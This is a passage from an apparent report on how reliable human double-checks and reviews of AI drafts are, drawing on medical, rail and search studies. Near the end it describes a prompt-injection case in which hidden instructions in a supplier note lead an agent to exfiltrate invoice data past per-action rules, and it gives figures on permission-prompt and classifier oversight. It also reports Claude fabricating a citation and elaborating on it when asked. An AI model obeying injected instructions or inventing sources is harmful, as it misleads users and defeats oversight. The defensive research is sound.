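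The loss came from an arrangement in which nobody would find out who had looked, and an organisation can change that while still having two people check. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, an earlier experiment of the same type, also found that the prospect of individual feedback reduced the effect, so the finding doesn't rest on a single sample.

In these experiments, both partners watched the same system at the same time, whereas a bank's checker usually works after the maker, and a second reviewer of an AI draft often works after the first. Cymek and Manzey (2022) studied sequential checks in which the second checker either knew the first one's result or didn't. Pairs did better than a single checker even when the second checker knew the result. The 24% example is therefore a risk to design against, but not the result an organisation should normally expect from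 adding a reviewer.

Laboratory results may understate the problem. Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?* reports on a later experiment by Cymek, in which people believed they were working with a robot. It notes that social loafing is hard to reproduce in a laboratory because participants know that someone is watching. Cymek told the site that researchers need to test skilled workers in their own workplaces. A payments clerk in the last hour of a long shift, whose approvals nobody examines, has more opportunity to slack off than a student in an experiment that takes less than an hour.

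More checkers can make matters worse if they all check together. *Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks*, an article by the safety consultancy Human Reliability, describes a process that kept going wrong and accumulated seven checks of the same thing, though the writer admits that the number may have grown in the retelling. Everyone checked at the same time, and each person probably assumed that someone else was doing it properly.

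### Independent and primed checks

Loafing concerns how hard the second person looks, but what they know beforehand also matters. A check is primed if the reviewer already knows the first party's answer or verdict, as the Revlon approver did, and independent if they don't.

Swain and Guttmann describe a primed check from an assembly plant. The rules required an inspector to look up the correct torque for a bolt in the inspection procedures, then watch the meter on the wrench while the assembler tightened it. Instead, the assembler called out, "Hey, Joe, I need an over-the-shoulder." Joe asked what the torque was supposed to be, and the assembler told him, so Joe had no way of knowing if the assembler had misread it. The assembler then tightened the bolt while looking back at Joe, not at the meter, until Joe said it was fine. A safety analyst who assumed that this inspection caught 90% of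 wrong settings would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of ten.

In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) had 198 people work in pairs for 32 minutes, looking for trains on the wrong route. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. Participants also did better when they only had to match one piece of information against another than when they had to combine and analyse several. Interruptions made no measurable difference. The experiment only compared pairs with other pairs, so it is evidence about how to organise a second check, not about whether to have one.

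#### What nurses do when a rule requires two of them

Hospitals have the most field evidence, because many require two nurses to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2021), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital. A reviewer then compared each dose with the patient's medical record to identify errors, without knowing how the nurses had checked it.

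Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did a primed check on 3,296 of these (92.5%) and an independent check on only 36 (1%). The remaining 231 got an incomplete check or none. An audit that looked only for two signatures would have shown high compliance.

Where the policy applied, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. Westbrook and colleagues conclude that primed checking conferred no benefit over single checking. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the interval is consistent with a worthwhile reduction as well as with none. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to support much of a conclusion about them.

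For another 1,577 doses, nurses could choose whether to ask a colleague for a check, and they did so for 416. The odds of an error were 29% lower for the checked doses, with an interval from 5% to 46%. The nurses may have paid more attention when they had asked for the check themselves, or the doses they chose may have differed from the rest in ways the analysis didn't capture. Either way, the result is a reason to doubt that a check required for everything gets the same quality of attention as one requested for a single dose. Double-checks took an average of 6.4 minutes each, or 107 hours per thousand doses.

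Simulations suggest that required checks disappoint partly because people often skip the part that matters. Staff in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, an exercise in giving opioid drugs safely, performed a median of one of the seven items on the double-check list. They checked the dose most often, but only 48% of them checked it. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* counted 29 errors that staff had made before the double-check and could still have corrected. All 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses checked the faulty step and still missed the error.

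#### A dispute over the evidence

In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), Koyama and colleagues reviewed 13 hospital studies and found insufficient evidence that a double-check leads to fewer errors than a single check. They rated only three studies as good, and one of those reported just how often staff followed the policy. They write that one of the other two showed a significant reduction in errors and the other showed no association.

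The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American non-profit that advises hospitals on drug errors, disagreed. Its *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them* counts both of the good studies as positive. One was observational, and the other was a randomised simulation in which a double-check was better than a single check at catching a wrong vial and, by a smaller margin, an error in a weight-based dose. ISMP adds that all seven studies that tested the effect found fewer errors with a double-check.

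Seven results in the same direction are some evidence, particularly when several studies were too small to detect a moderate effect. They are weaker evidence if the studies share a bias, and five of the 13 relied at least partly on staff reporting errors themselves. The two sides also disagree less than their exchange suggests. Koyama and colleagues found too little evidence of a benefit, which isn't the same as finding no benefit, and ISMP wants hospitals to reserve independent checks for a few especially dangerous drugs and tasks. Both complain that hardly any studies recorded whether the checks were independent. According to ISMP, none of the 13 compared error rates under independent and primed checks.

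The case for independence therefore rests mainly on the rail experiment, the reasoning about shared mistakes, and the two good hospital studies, whose checks ISMP describes as independent. These sources aren't fully independent of one another, since Westbrook is an author of the rail experiment, the ward study and the review.

### Making checks of AI drafts more independent

A person who reads an AI draft and decides whether to accept it is making a primed check, because they have seen the first party's answer. Most review software works this way. An organisation can change this for at least part of the work, but each change has a drawback.

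#### Record an answer before seeing the draft's

The reviewer of an AI-drafted payment could read the invoice, type the amount and account number into two empty boxes beside it, and only then see what the AI system entered. Software could compare the two sets of entries and flag any difference. For an insurance claim, the reviewer could record a decision and the main reason for it before opening the AI system's recommendation.

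Researchers who enter data from paper forms have long used a similar method, called double entry. Barchard and Pace (2011) randomly assigned 195 students to enter data once, enter it and check it by eye, or enter it twice and let software find the differences. The students who checked by eye left about thirty times as many errors as those who used double entry, and did not do significantly better than those who never checked. This is because someone comparing two numbers by eye can glance at them and feel that they match, whereas someone typing a number has to read it. The same reason probably applies to other work, but the size of the gap won't carry over, because copying from a form is easier to get right than judging a claim.

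At thirty seconds a draft, typing two fields for 10,000 drafts takes about 83 hours. Reviewers will also make typing errors, and someone has to look into each mismatch. This only works for answers short enough to write down before seeing the draft, so a reviewer can't use it to check a whole twenty-page report.

#### Work out the critical items again

A reviewer can still independently redo the few parts of a long draft where an error would do the most harm, such as the total in a financial report or the dose in a letter to a patient. In their handbook, Swain and Guttmann assumed a miss rate of 1% for checkers who take a measurement themselves, 10% for those who follow a checklist and 20% for those who check without written materials. These rates are estimates, but their ranking fits the evidence on double entry.

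If reviewers rework only the critical parts of a draft, the rest gets an ordinary reading at best, so an error in a part nobody thought critical is likely to survive. Reworking everything would be worse, though. If each check took as long as the nurses' 6.4 minutes, 10,000 drafts would need over a thousand hours, and ISMP identifies lack of time as a recurring reason double-checks fail. It expects a few well-placed independent checks to achieve more than a large number of them.

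#### Use a different source or method

Hiding the answer doesn't help catch an error in the source material that both parties use. Swain and Guttmann give the example of a customer who gives an accountant a false but believable record of expenses. The tax return will be wrong even if the accountant's arithmetic is perfect. Similarly, a reviewer who types the account number from a forged invoice will agree with the AI system that read it, unless they also check it against bank details the company already holds.

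The tax example also covers people who check their own work. Someone who adds up a column from top to bottom twice will tend to repeat the mistake, so Swain and Guttmann assign high dependence to the two attempts. They assign low dependence if the second attempt goes from bottom to top, though a badly written 3 may look like an 8 both times. If the person waits a day and starts afresh, Swain and Guttmann treat the arithmetic in the two attempts as independent. Waiting doesn't help with an ambiguous instruction on the form, because the person will probably interpret it the same way the next day.

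That last point applies to asking an AI system to check its own draft. Human Reliability used Claude to help write its article on checking, and an earlier version cited a paper that Claude had made up, including a journal and page numbers. When the writer asked about the paper, Claude described its methods and results in detail. The error was discovered when a reader tried to find the paper and couldn't. The reader's search was bound to fail if the paper didn't exist, whereas questioning Claude only produced more material from the same source.

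Separate sources cost money to maintain, and they go out of date. If suppliers change banks and nobody updates the file, reviewers will see many mismatches that aren't errors, and may start approving mismatches without investigating them.

A different kind of reviewer can also help. Swain and Guttmann halve the checker's assumed miss rate when a plant operator checks a maintenance worker instead of another operator, because they expect the operator to take more care over an outsider's work. For an AI draft, that might mean pairing a reviewer who knows the client with one who knows the regulations. But each may lack the knowledge to check the other's part, so some errors will have only one reviewer able to catch them.

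#### Keep verdicts away from the next reviewer

When two people review the same draft, the second should see the draft and the evidence but not the first reviewer's conclusion. Review software often reveals that conclusion through a green tick or a colleague's name beside the item. Hiding these until both people have recorded a decision takes little programming.

An independent second check takes more of the reviewers' time. The second reviewer can't concentrate on the passages that worried the first, and both may spend an hour on the same harmless oddity. Someone also has to settle their disagreements. One compromise is to pass on questions without answers, so that the second reviewer sees "check the exchange rate on page four" but not "I checked the exchange rate and it's fine". This gives up some independence because it steers the second reviewer towards page four and away from other pages.

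In the earlier example, reducing the dependence between the two reviewers from high to low would cut the number of faulty drafts released from 60 to 24. None of these measures is likely to eliminate the dependence, because subtle errors are hard for any reviewer to catch.

### When reviewers should work together

Independent checking assumes that reviewers know what they are looking for. In *Why are four eyes better than two?*, Nihei, Terashima and colleagues (2002) tested what happens when reviewers don't. They planted 20 errors in two Japanese texts and asked students to correct the misprints without telling them what kinds there were. Ten were surface errors, such as a missing or wrong character. The other ten made sense as words but not in context, such as "nurse" where the passage required "doctor". Sixteen students worked alone, and sixteen pairs shared one booklet and discussed what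 they found.

The pairs found 9.9 errors on average and the individuals 6.3. Nearly all of the difference came from surface errors, of which pairs found 5.6 and individuals 2.4. Two people working separately at the individuals' rate would have found only 4.9 surface errors between them even if they never found the same one, so discussion achieved more than adding a second person could have. Nihei and colleagues think that people normally read for meaning and correct small slips without noticing them, and that a partner's discoveries interrupt this habit. Consistent with this, individuals who read more slowly tended to find fewer surface errors, although that result narrowly missed statistical significance.

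Discussion helped much less with errors of context. Pairs found 4.4 and individuals 3.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two people who worked separately and missed errors independently would have found about 6.2 between them. That figure would be lower if some errors were hard for everyone, but discussion may well have reduced the benefit of having two readers. Pairs also took 28 minutes per text, compared with 18 for individuals, so counting both members' time, they used about three times as much working time.

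Discussion is probably most useful early on, when a team starts reviewing a new kind of AI draft and doesn't yet know what errors to expect. Reviewers could go through a sample together and write down the kinds of error they find. For example, one reviewer might notice that a contract has correct clauses that refer to the wrong schedule, and the others would then know to look for that. After that, they can check drafts separately and meet again only to discuss the items they disagree on.

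Reviewers should record their decisions before they meet. In the randomised drug simulation that ISMP cites, more experienced colleagues talked some inexperienced nurses out of acting on errors they suspected.

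## When people catch errors in AI drafts

Most reviews of AI drafts are primed checks. Researchers have begun to plant errors in the drafts and count how many the reviewers miss. Much of this work involves doctors, because hospitals adopted AI drafting early and a missed error can hurt a patient.

### Doctors reviewing replies to patients

Many American patients write to their doctor through a website, and more than 100 health systems use AI to help with the replies. In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors notice errors in drafted replies. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that they asked 20 practising primary-care doctors to review, edit and send 18 AI drafts in a simulated inbox. Four drafts contained serious errors. One misspelled a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed the signs of a possible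 blood clot. The fourth gave generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and only one doctor corrected all four. The average doctor missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts, according to a summary of the study, PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft without edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% of the doctors must have edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that assumed every edited draft had been properly checked would have been wrong about those doctors.

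In a survey afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts and 75% considered them safe to use. Asking reviewers what they think of a tool is a poor substitute for measuring the errors they miss.

All the doctors worked from AI drafts, so the study can't show how often they would have made the same mistakes when writing from scratch. Some might have overlooked the blood clot anyway. The study was also a small simulation with only four errors, so "two thirds" can't be used as a miss rate for other work.

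Evidence from live use is more encouraging. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In the live pilots, doctors used few of the drafts, and nearly all of those needed editing before being sent, so the doctors weren't approving everything they saw. But the drafts were generally longer than doctors' own replies, so some of the editing may have been to shorten them rather than to correct errors.

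*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, looked for signs that doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who didn't. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show what the doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

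### Better results, and one from software

Reviewers have done better in some other tests. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI scribes, which draft clinical notes from recorded consultations, includes published figures on human reviewers. In one benchmark of notes with incorrect content, one doctor judged 81% of the notes correctly and another judged 69%. These figures count sound notes passed as well as faulty notes stopped, so they don't translate into miss rates of 19% and 31%.

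In another study, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of the omissions, which Fox and colleagues regard as an optimistic upper bound. Twelve radiologists who looked for missing words in text found 62% on average, with individual scores from 42% to 92%. This is an easier task than noticing a missing fact, because a missing word often leaves a sentence that doesn't make sense. Even so, the weakest reader missed about seven times as many errors as the strongest, so an organisation that measures only its reviewers' average performance may know little about any particular reviewer.

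For software, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They were confident in their reviews but missed silent defects, which are faults that cause no visible failure. They ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would show whether the specific code was wrong. A programmer learns little about silent defects from seeing that the code runs. The warning in the Revlon case shared this weakness, since it would have looked the same for a correct payment.

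### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output in place of one's own search for evidence. Dratsch and colleagues measured it in an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious each looked. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

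| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestions were right, but when they were wrong, the most experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the least experienced. Even the most experienced got more than half of those cases wrong. A manager who looked only at the cases with correct suggestions would have seen no reason to pay for senior reviewers.

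The table doesn't compare either column with unaided work, so some of the gap could reflect help from correct suggestions rather than harm from wrong ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that made this comparison and found both effects. The review reports that incorrect AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below the unaided level, while correct advice raised the probability of a right decision tenfold. The tenfold figure presumably refers to odds, since a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold. Automation bias therefore comes with a benefit, which would be lost if reviewers were told to ignore the AI system.

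Anchoring is a related problem. People are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own, as Mitchell and colleagues note in their survey of earlier research. The same could happen with a colleague's draft, because anchoring depends on the order in which people see things rather than on trust in machines. Dratsch's results could come from anchoring or from trust in AI, since all the radiologists believed the suggestions came from AI.

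A complete draft also changes the question a reviewer answers. A doctor writing a reply from scratch has to work out what is wrong with the child. If a polished draft already discusses stomach viruses, the doctor only has to decide whether it is acceptable, and it might be acceptable as advice about stomach viruses even if the child has something else. Asking reviewers to record a brief answer of their own first, as with the invoice fields in the previous section, makes them consider the original question.

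### Fluent writing

AI drafts rarely contain the slips that reveal a careless human author. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* lists a study by Kaur and colleagues that compared ten replies to patients from real doctors with ten from GPT-3.5, an older language model. Health professionals rated the AI replies higher for readability and empathy but saw no significant difference in accuracy. A reader who took the better writing as a sign of greater accuracy would therefore have been mistaken.

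It is harder to show that fluency makes reviewers miss more errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern that none of the studies it identified had tested directly. A proper test would give reviewers the same errors in polished and clumsy versions of the same draft. Biro's experiment also complicates the claim, because at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed the misspelled drug name, the sort of visible slip that fluent text is supposed to lack. They may have been reading for meaning, as Nihei's Japanese students probably were when they overlooked misprints.

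### Omissions

A missing allergy is harder for a reviewer to catch than a wrong dose, because nothing on the page draws attention to it. Such omissions matter because they are common in AI drafts. Fox and colleagues cite three audits of AI scribes in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors.

Researchers tested whether AI judges, language models that compare a note with the transcript and look for problems, could detect omissions. They made copies of accurate notes with one error each, then measured how often a judge scored the faulty copy below the original. A rate of 0.5 is no better than chance. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Rewording the instructions or letting the judges vote didn't produce usable detection.

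The judge did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each one appeared in the note. This replaced the question "Is anything missing?" with specific ones such as "Does the note mention the penicillin allergy?" One version caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the sound ones. It did badly when a note had lost its main statement of a fact but still mentioned the fact elsewhere.

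There is little evidence that people, like AI judges, miss omissions more often than factual errors. According to Fox and colleagues, the doctors in Biro's experiment caught between a quarter and a third of each, though with only four faulty drafts the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Still, a doctor who knows what a reply about chest pain should contain can notice when something is missing. Listing the essential facts before reading the draft ought to help people for the same reason it helps AI judges, but Fox and colleagues tested it only on the judges.

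### When errors become rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues drew attention to this low-prevalence effect in 2005, with baggage screening in mind. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that making targets rarer in laboratory searches has raised the miss rate from about 10% to between 30% and 40%. HealthManagement's *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes an experiment in which specialists missed 30% of cancers in their normal workflow but 12% of the same cancers when half the cases they saw were cancers.

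#### A shift in the threshold

Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets didn't change reliably.

A simple model shows how this raises the miss rate. Suppose a reviewer forms a suspicion score for each draft. The scores vary around 0 for sound drafts and around *d* for faulty ones, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The reviewer rejects any draft that scores above a threshold *t*. If Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*, then

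miss rate = Φ(*t* − *d*)

share of sound drafts rejected = 1 − Φ(*t*)

Suppose *d* is 2 and 500 of 10,000 drafts are faulty. With the threshold at 1, the reviewer misses 16% of the faulty drafts, or 79, and sends back 1,507 sound ones. Raising the threshold to 1.5 means the reviewer misses 31%, or 154, but sends back only 635 sound ones.

The higher threshold nearly doubles the misses but halves the total number of mistakes, so it makes sense if all mistakes are equally bad. It is the wrong choice if releasing one error does more harm than about twelve needless rejections. A reviewer whose colleagues complain about every rejected draft, and who never hears about the errors that got through, has a strong incentive to set the threshold too high.

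Mind wandering may also be part of the explanation. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time, and concluded that mind wandering was the main reason people missed the rarer targets. The two accounts are hard to separate, because someone whose mind is wandering and who keeps pressing "nothing here" will also raise fewer false alarms.

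#### How far it applies to AI drafts

Biro and colleagues suggested that the doctors in their study may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. But faulty drafts weren't especially rare (four of 18, or 22%), and the study didn't vary their rate, so this explanation remains a guess.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment that did vary what the reviewer expected, but the reviewer was an AI model. It checked AI drafts of company financial figures and could look up lines in the original statements. When its instructions gave the error rate as 3% instead of the true 30%, it made 7.2 fewer lookups per draft on average. In a related experiment, with no lookups the reviewer caught none of the faulty drafts, with three it caught 48%, and with nine it caught all of them. According to the paper, this test shows nothing directly about people.

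The effect may be smaller in an office than in a laboratory. Caruso and colleagues found a stronger shift in experiments where people learned after every trial whether they were right, and few reviewers of AI drafts get such feedback. In some classification tasks without feedback, people do the opposite and widen their idea of what counts as a target. A reviewer of very good drafts might start sending them back over trivial wording. The meta-analysis may also overstate the effect, since smaller studies reported larger effects.

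However, expecting errors to be rare may be enough to make people miss them. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. The students received no feedback during the main part of the experiment, but they knew in advance what share of the images were cancerous. When that share was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. A supplier's claim that its AI system is 99% accurate could have a similar effect on reviewers.

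A majority vote of seven students did slightly worse than a single student, because when each reviewer is more likely to miss an error than to catch it, the majority will usually miss it too. Letting any one reviewer stop a draft avoids this problem, but adding reviewers will then stop more sound drafts.

AI errors aren't always rare. Fox and colleagues cite their own audit of three commercial scribes, in which 31% of 565 notes had at least one verified failure. Low prevalence doesn't explain missed errors well in drafts like these, but it becomes more of a concern as systems improve. Reviewers of AI drafts probably also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer, but the laboratory figures shouldn't go into a risk calculation. The payment example at the start is pessimistic because it assumes that the miss rate triples when faulty drafts fall from 5% to 1%. In the laboratory studies,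 increases of about that size came from drops that started at a much higher prevalence, usually 50%.

### Aids for the reviewer

#### Explanations and confidence scores

According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an AI system's explanations of its answers don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. An explanation comes from the same system as the error, so it may just be more persuasive text. It is more useful when it points to something the reviewer can quickly verify, such as the invoice line behind a total.

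A confidence score can direct people to the drafts most likely to be wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers gave people the 122 questions on which an AI model was least confident, 76 of which it had got wrong. But showing people the model's leading answers helped them only on the questions it had got right. On the others, it produced no meaningful gain, and people adopted the wrong answer more often than not.

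This suggests using the model's confidence to choose which items a person works on, and hiding the model's answer until the person has recorded their own. It doesn't show whether printing "62% confident" beside a draft would help. The score could help only if it were lower on faulty drafts, including those with the most serious errors, than on sound ones.

#### Source links

A link lets the reviewer compare a claim with its evidence, but only if they open it. Some users take the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy, so links can reassure people who never open them. Even with the source in view, the clinicians mentioned earlier missed about half of the omissions.

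Whether people catch errors depends heavily on how long checking takes. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI system more as its output becomes harder to corroborate. A link to a 90-page contract saves the reviewer very little time, but with a link that opens the relevant clause beside the draft, checking takes almost no time. Links don't show what the AI system left out, so to find omissions the reviewer has to start from the source and check the draft against it.

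#### Warnings and training

A notice that "AI can make mistakes" appears on sound and faulty drafts alike, so it can't help a reviewer tell them apart. At best it makes reviewers more ready to flag a problem in any draft, and people soon get used to a message that never changes. A warning about a specific passage is more informative, provided such warnings are right often enough that people keep reading them.

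Training can shift the threshold too. Wolfe's group gave people feedback during short bursts of searches in which targets were common. Those people remained more willing to report targets when they returned to searches in which targets were rare. Epping and colleagues tried something similar on a working platform where people label medical images for rewards. Only 20% of the images that needed labels showed cancerous cells. People missed fewer of these cells when half of the practice images, which came with feedback, were cancerous than when 20% were. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses. A review screen could ask "How likely is it that this draft contains a serious error?" instead of offering an "approve" button.

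Letting people take back their last answer helps them correct hasty clicks, but not errors they never noticed. It eliminated the low-prevalence effect in one experiment, but *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* reports that later work found only a marginal benefit in difficult searches.

#### AI critics

A second AI system can look for problems before the reviewer reads the draft. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst 30, but together they caught 93. The systems therefore caught partly different errors, as a good second reviewer should. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. Litvak didn't count false positives, so it isn't clear how many harmless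 passages a reader would have to check to find the 93 errors.

False positives can outnumber real catches when few drafts contain errors. Suppose an organisation has 10,000 drafts, of which 5% have an omission, and uses the version of Fox's method that catches 36.9% of omissions and wrongly flags 6.2% of sound notes. It would flag about 185 faulty drafts and 589 sound ones, so about three in four flags would be false. If 30% of the drafts had an omission, only about 28% of the flags would be false. The method therefore becomes less useful as drafts improve, and reviewers who find that most flags are wrong may stop investigating them.

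The method's performance also changed when Fox and colleagues moved from constructed errors to real notes from commercial scribes, so buyers would need to test a critic on their own drafts. Someone also has to decide which flags are genuine, which can be hard. In one study Fox and colleagues cite, ten clinicians agreed only modestly about which of an AI judge's flags were real.

None of this shows whether people with a critic release fewer serious errors than people without one. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites a relevant study of programmers, in which reviewers with AI assistance reported more low-severity issues but not more high-severity ones. The extra comments may have drawn their attention to easy problems. Reviewers could guard against this by recording their own concerns before they see the critic's.

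### Conditions that favour catching errors

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is and whether the available interventions work. The conditions below concern the first two factors. The ratings apply to people reviewing AI drafts, so strong evidence from another task counts for less.

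| Condition | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise in the task | Very experienced radiologists were right in 45.5% of cases with a wrong suggestion, against 19.8% for inexperienced ones | Moderate: a controlled experiment, but with simulated AI advice |
| A prior answer of one's own | People agree more with AI decisions they see first; people shown a model's answers often adopted wrong ones | Moderate for the problem, weaker for the remedy |
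| A source to compare with | Clinicians with the source beside them found 50.4% of omissions | Weak to moderate: no comparison here with the same task without a source |
| Cheap verification | People defer more when an output is harder to corroborate | Moderate, mostly from medical decisions |
| A check that would come out differently if the draft were wrong | People who ran generic checks on an agent's code missed silent defects | Weak: one study of 36 people |
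| A list of facts the draft must contain | AI judges detected omissions better when they checked fact by fact | Good for AI judges, indirect for people |
| A realistic expectation of errors | Rare targets raise miss rates; practice with more frequent targets lowers them | Strong for visual search, weak for written drafts |
| An AI critic alongside the reviewer | Critics catch many planted errors, but programmers with AI help found no more serious defects | Good that critics find errors, weak that reviewers then release fewer |

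## Choosing what to block, what to read and how long to check

A program could have caught some of the errors in the cases and experiments so far, by refusing a credit of $81 trillion or checking a misspelled drug name against a list of real drugs. The advice about stomach viruses for a child with diabetic ketoacidosis needed a reader with medical knowledge and time to think. If an organisation sends all its drafts through the same review, that reader spends time on checks that software does better.

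### Sorting the work

It helps to start from the errors that would matter and ask three questions about each.

1. Could a program detect it from data the organisation already holds? If so, and if items that fail the test are almost never legitimate, the test should be a hard block. If they are sometimes legitimate, the software should hold them for a person. If the data arrive only afterwards, as a bank statement does, the test becomes a reconciliation.
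2. If no program can detect it, would the error be costly or impossible to undo? Items that could contain such an error go to a person before release.
3. Is the error cheap and easy to undo? Items that could contain only errors like this can go out without individual review, and someone examines a sample later.

If a large payment goes through both automatic tests and human review, the reviewer needn't repeat the software's tests. A mistake is easy to undo only if someone would notice it in time. A programmer can roll back a change that corrupts a few records each night if a colleague spots it on the first day, but after three months the backups may be corrupted too.

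*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for AI agents. Deny rules come first and override everything else, allow rules then let low-risk actions through, and a person decides the rest. An action nobody foresaw therefore goes to a person. The categories are hard to draw, because coarse ones block safe work and fine ones need constant maintenance.

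Rules that examine one action at a time can also miss a violation spread over several. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a rule about either would let the file through. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks what each file was made from. It detected 89.2% of 120 steps that broke the user's instructions. When used to block actions outright, it cut the share of unsafe actions that one agent completed from 43.3% to 5.0%.

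### Soft warnings

Software often can't determine whether an unusual item is wrong. For example, a doctor may have a good reason to prescribe two drugs that interact. A warning that the doctor can dismiss provides the information without preventing the treatment.

Hospitals have tested such warnings for years. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies, of which 58 reported better prescribing. Only eight of the 13 randomised trials, which were the better-designed studies, found improvements, compared with 50 of the 56 other studies. One of those eight trials tested something close to a hard block, so it is poor evidence for soft warnings. *The role of electronic health records systems in de-implementing low-value care*, which reviewed attempts to stop doctors from ordering unnecessary care, found favourable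 results for alerts in only 12 of 28 studies.

Forcing people to respond to a warning doesn't necessarily make them reconsider. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) assigned 1,963 clinicians to one of two warnings about combining the blood thinner warfarin with certain painkillers. Clinicians heeded the warning that required a response 25% of the time and the one that only appeared on the screen 28% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

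People who supervise AI agents see warnings far more often than that. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the prompts are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers do a coding task and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped it. The share who did was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

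The testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through, so adding them to the classifier would have achieved almost nothing. They missed 86% of dangerous commands overall and 95% of those 116, which gives a dependence of about 62% by the formula used earlier for two reviewers. The result may not carry over to programmers working on their own code, since the testers had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic sells the product, and it doesn't report how many safe commands the classifier would have blocked in the same test.

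Users do reject other kinds of request, including 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some of those rejections must be about taste rather than safety, but they suggest that people review requests more carefully when they are asked less often and about something they understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a user asked to approve "python3 setup.py" can't see what the script contains.

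A warning is therefore most useful when it is rare, refers to a particular item and states the consequence. The screen of 711 warnings that the London trader dismissed met none of these conditions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends telling users whether they can undo an action and reserving stronger warnings for actions they can't undo.

### Hard blocks and the work they stop

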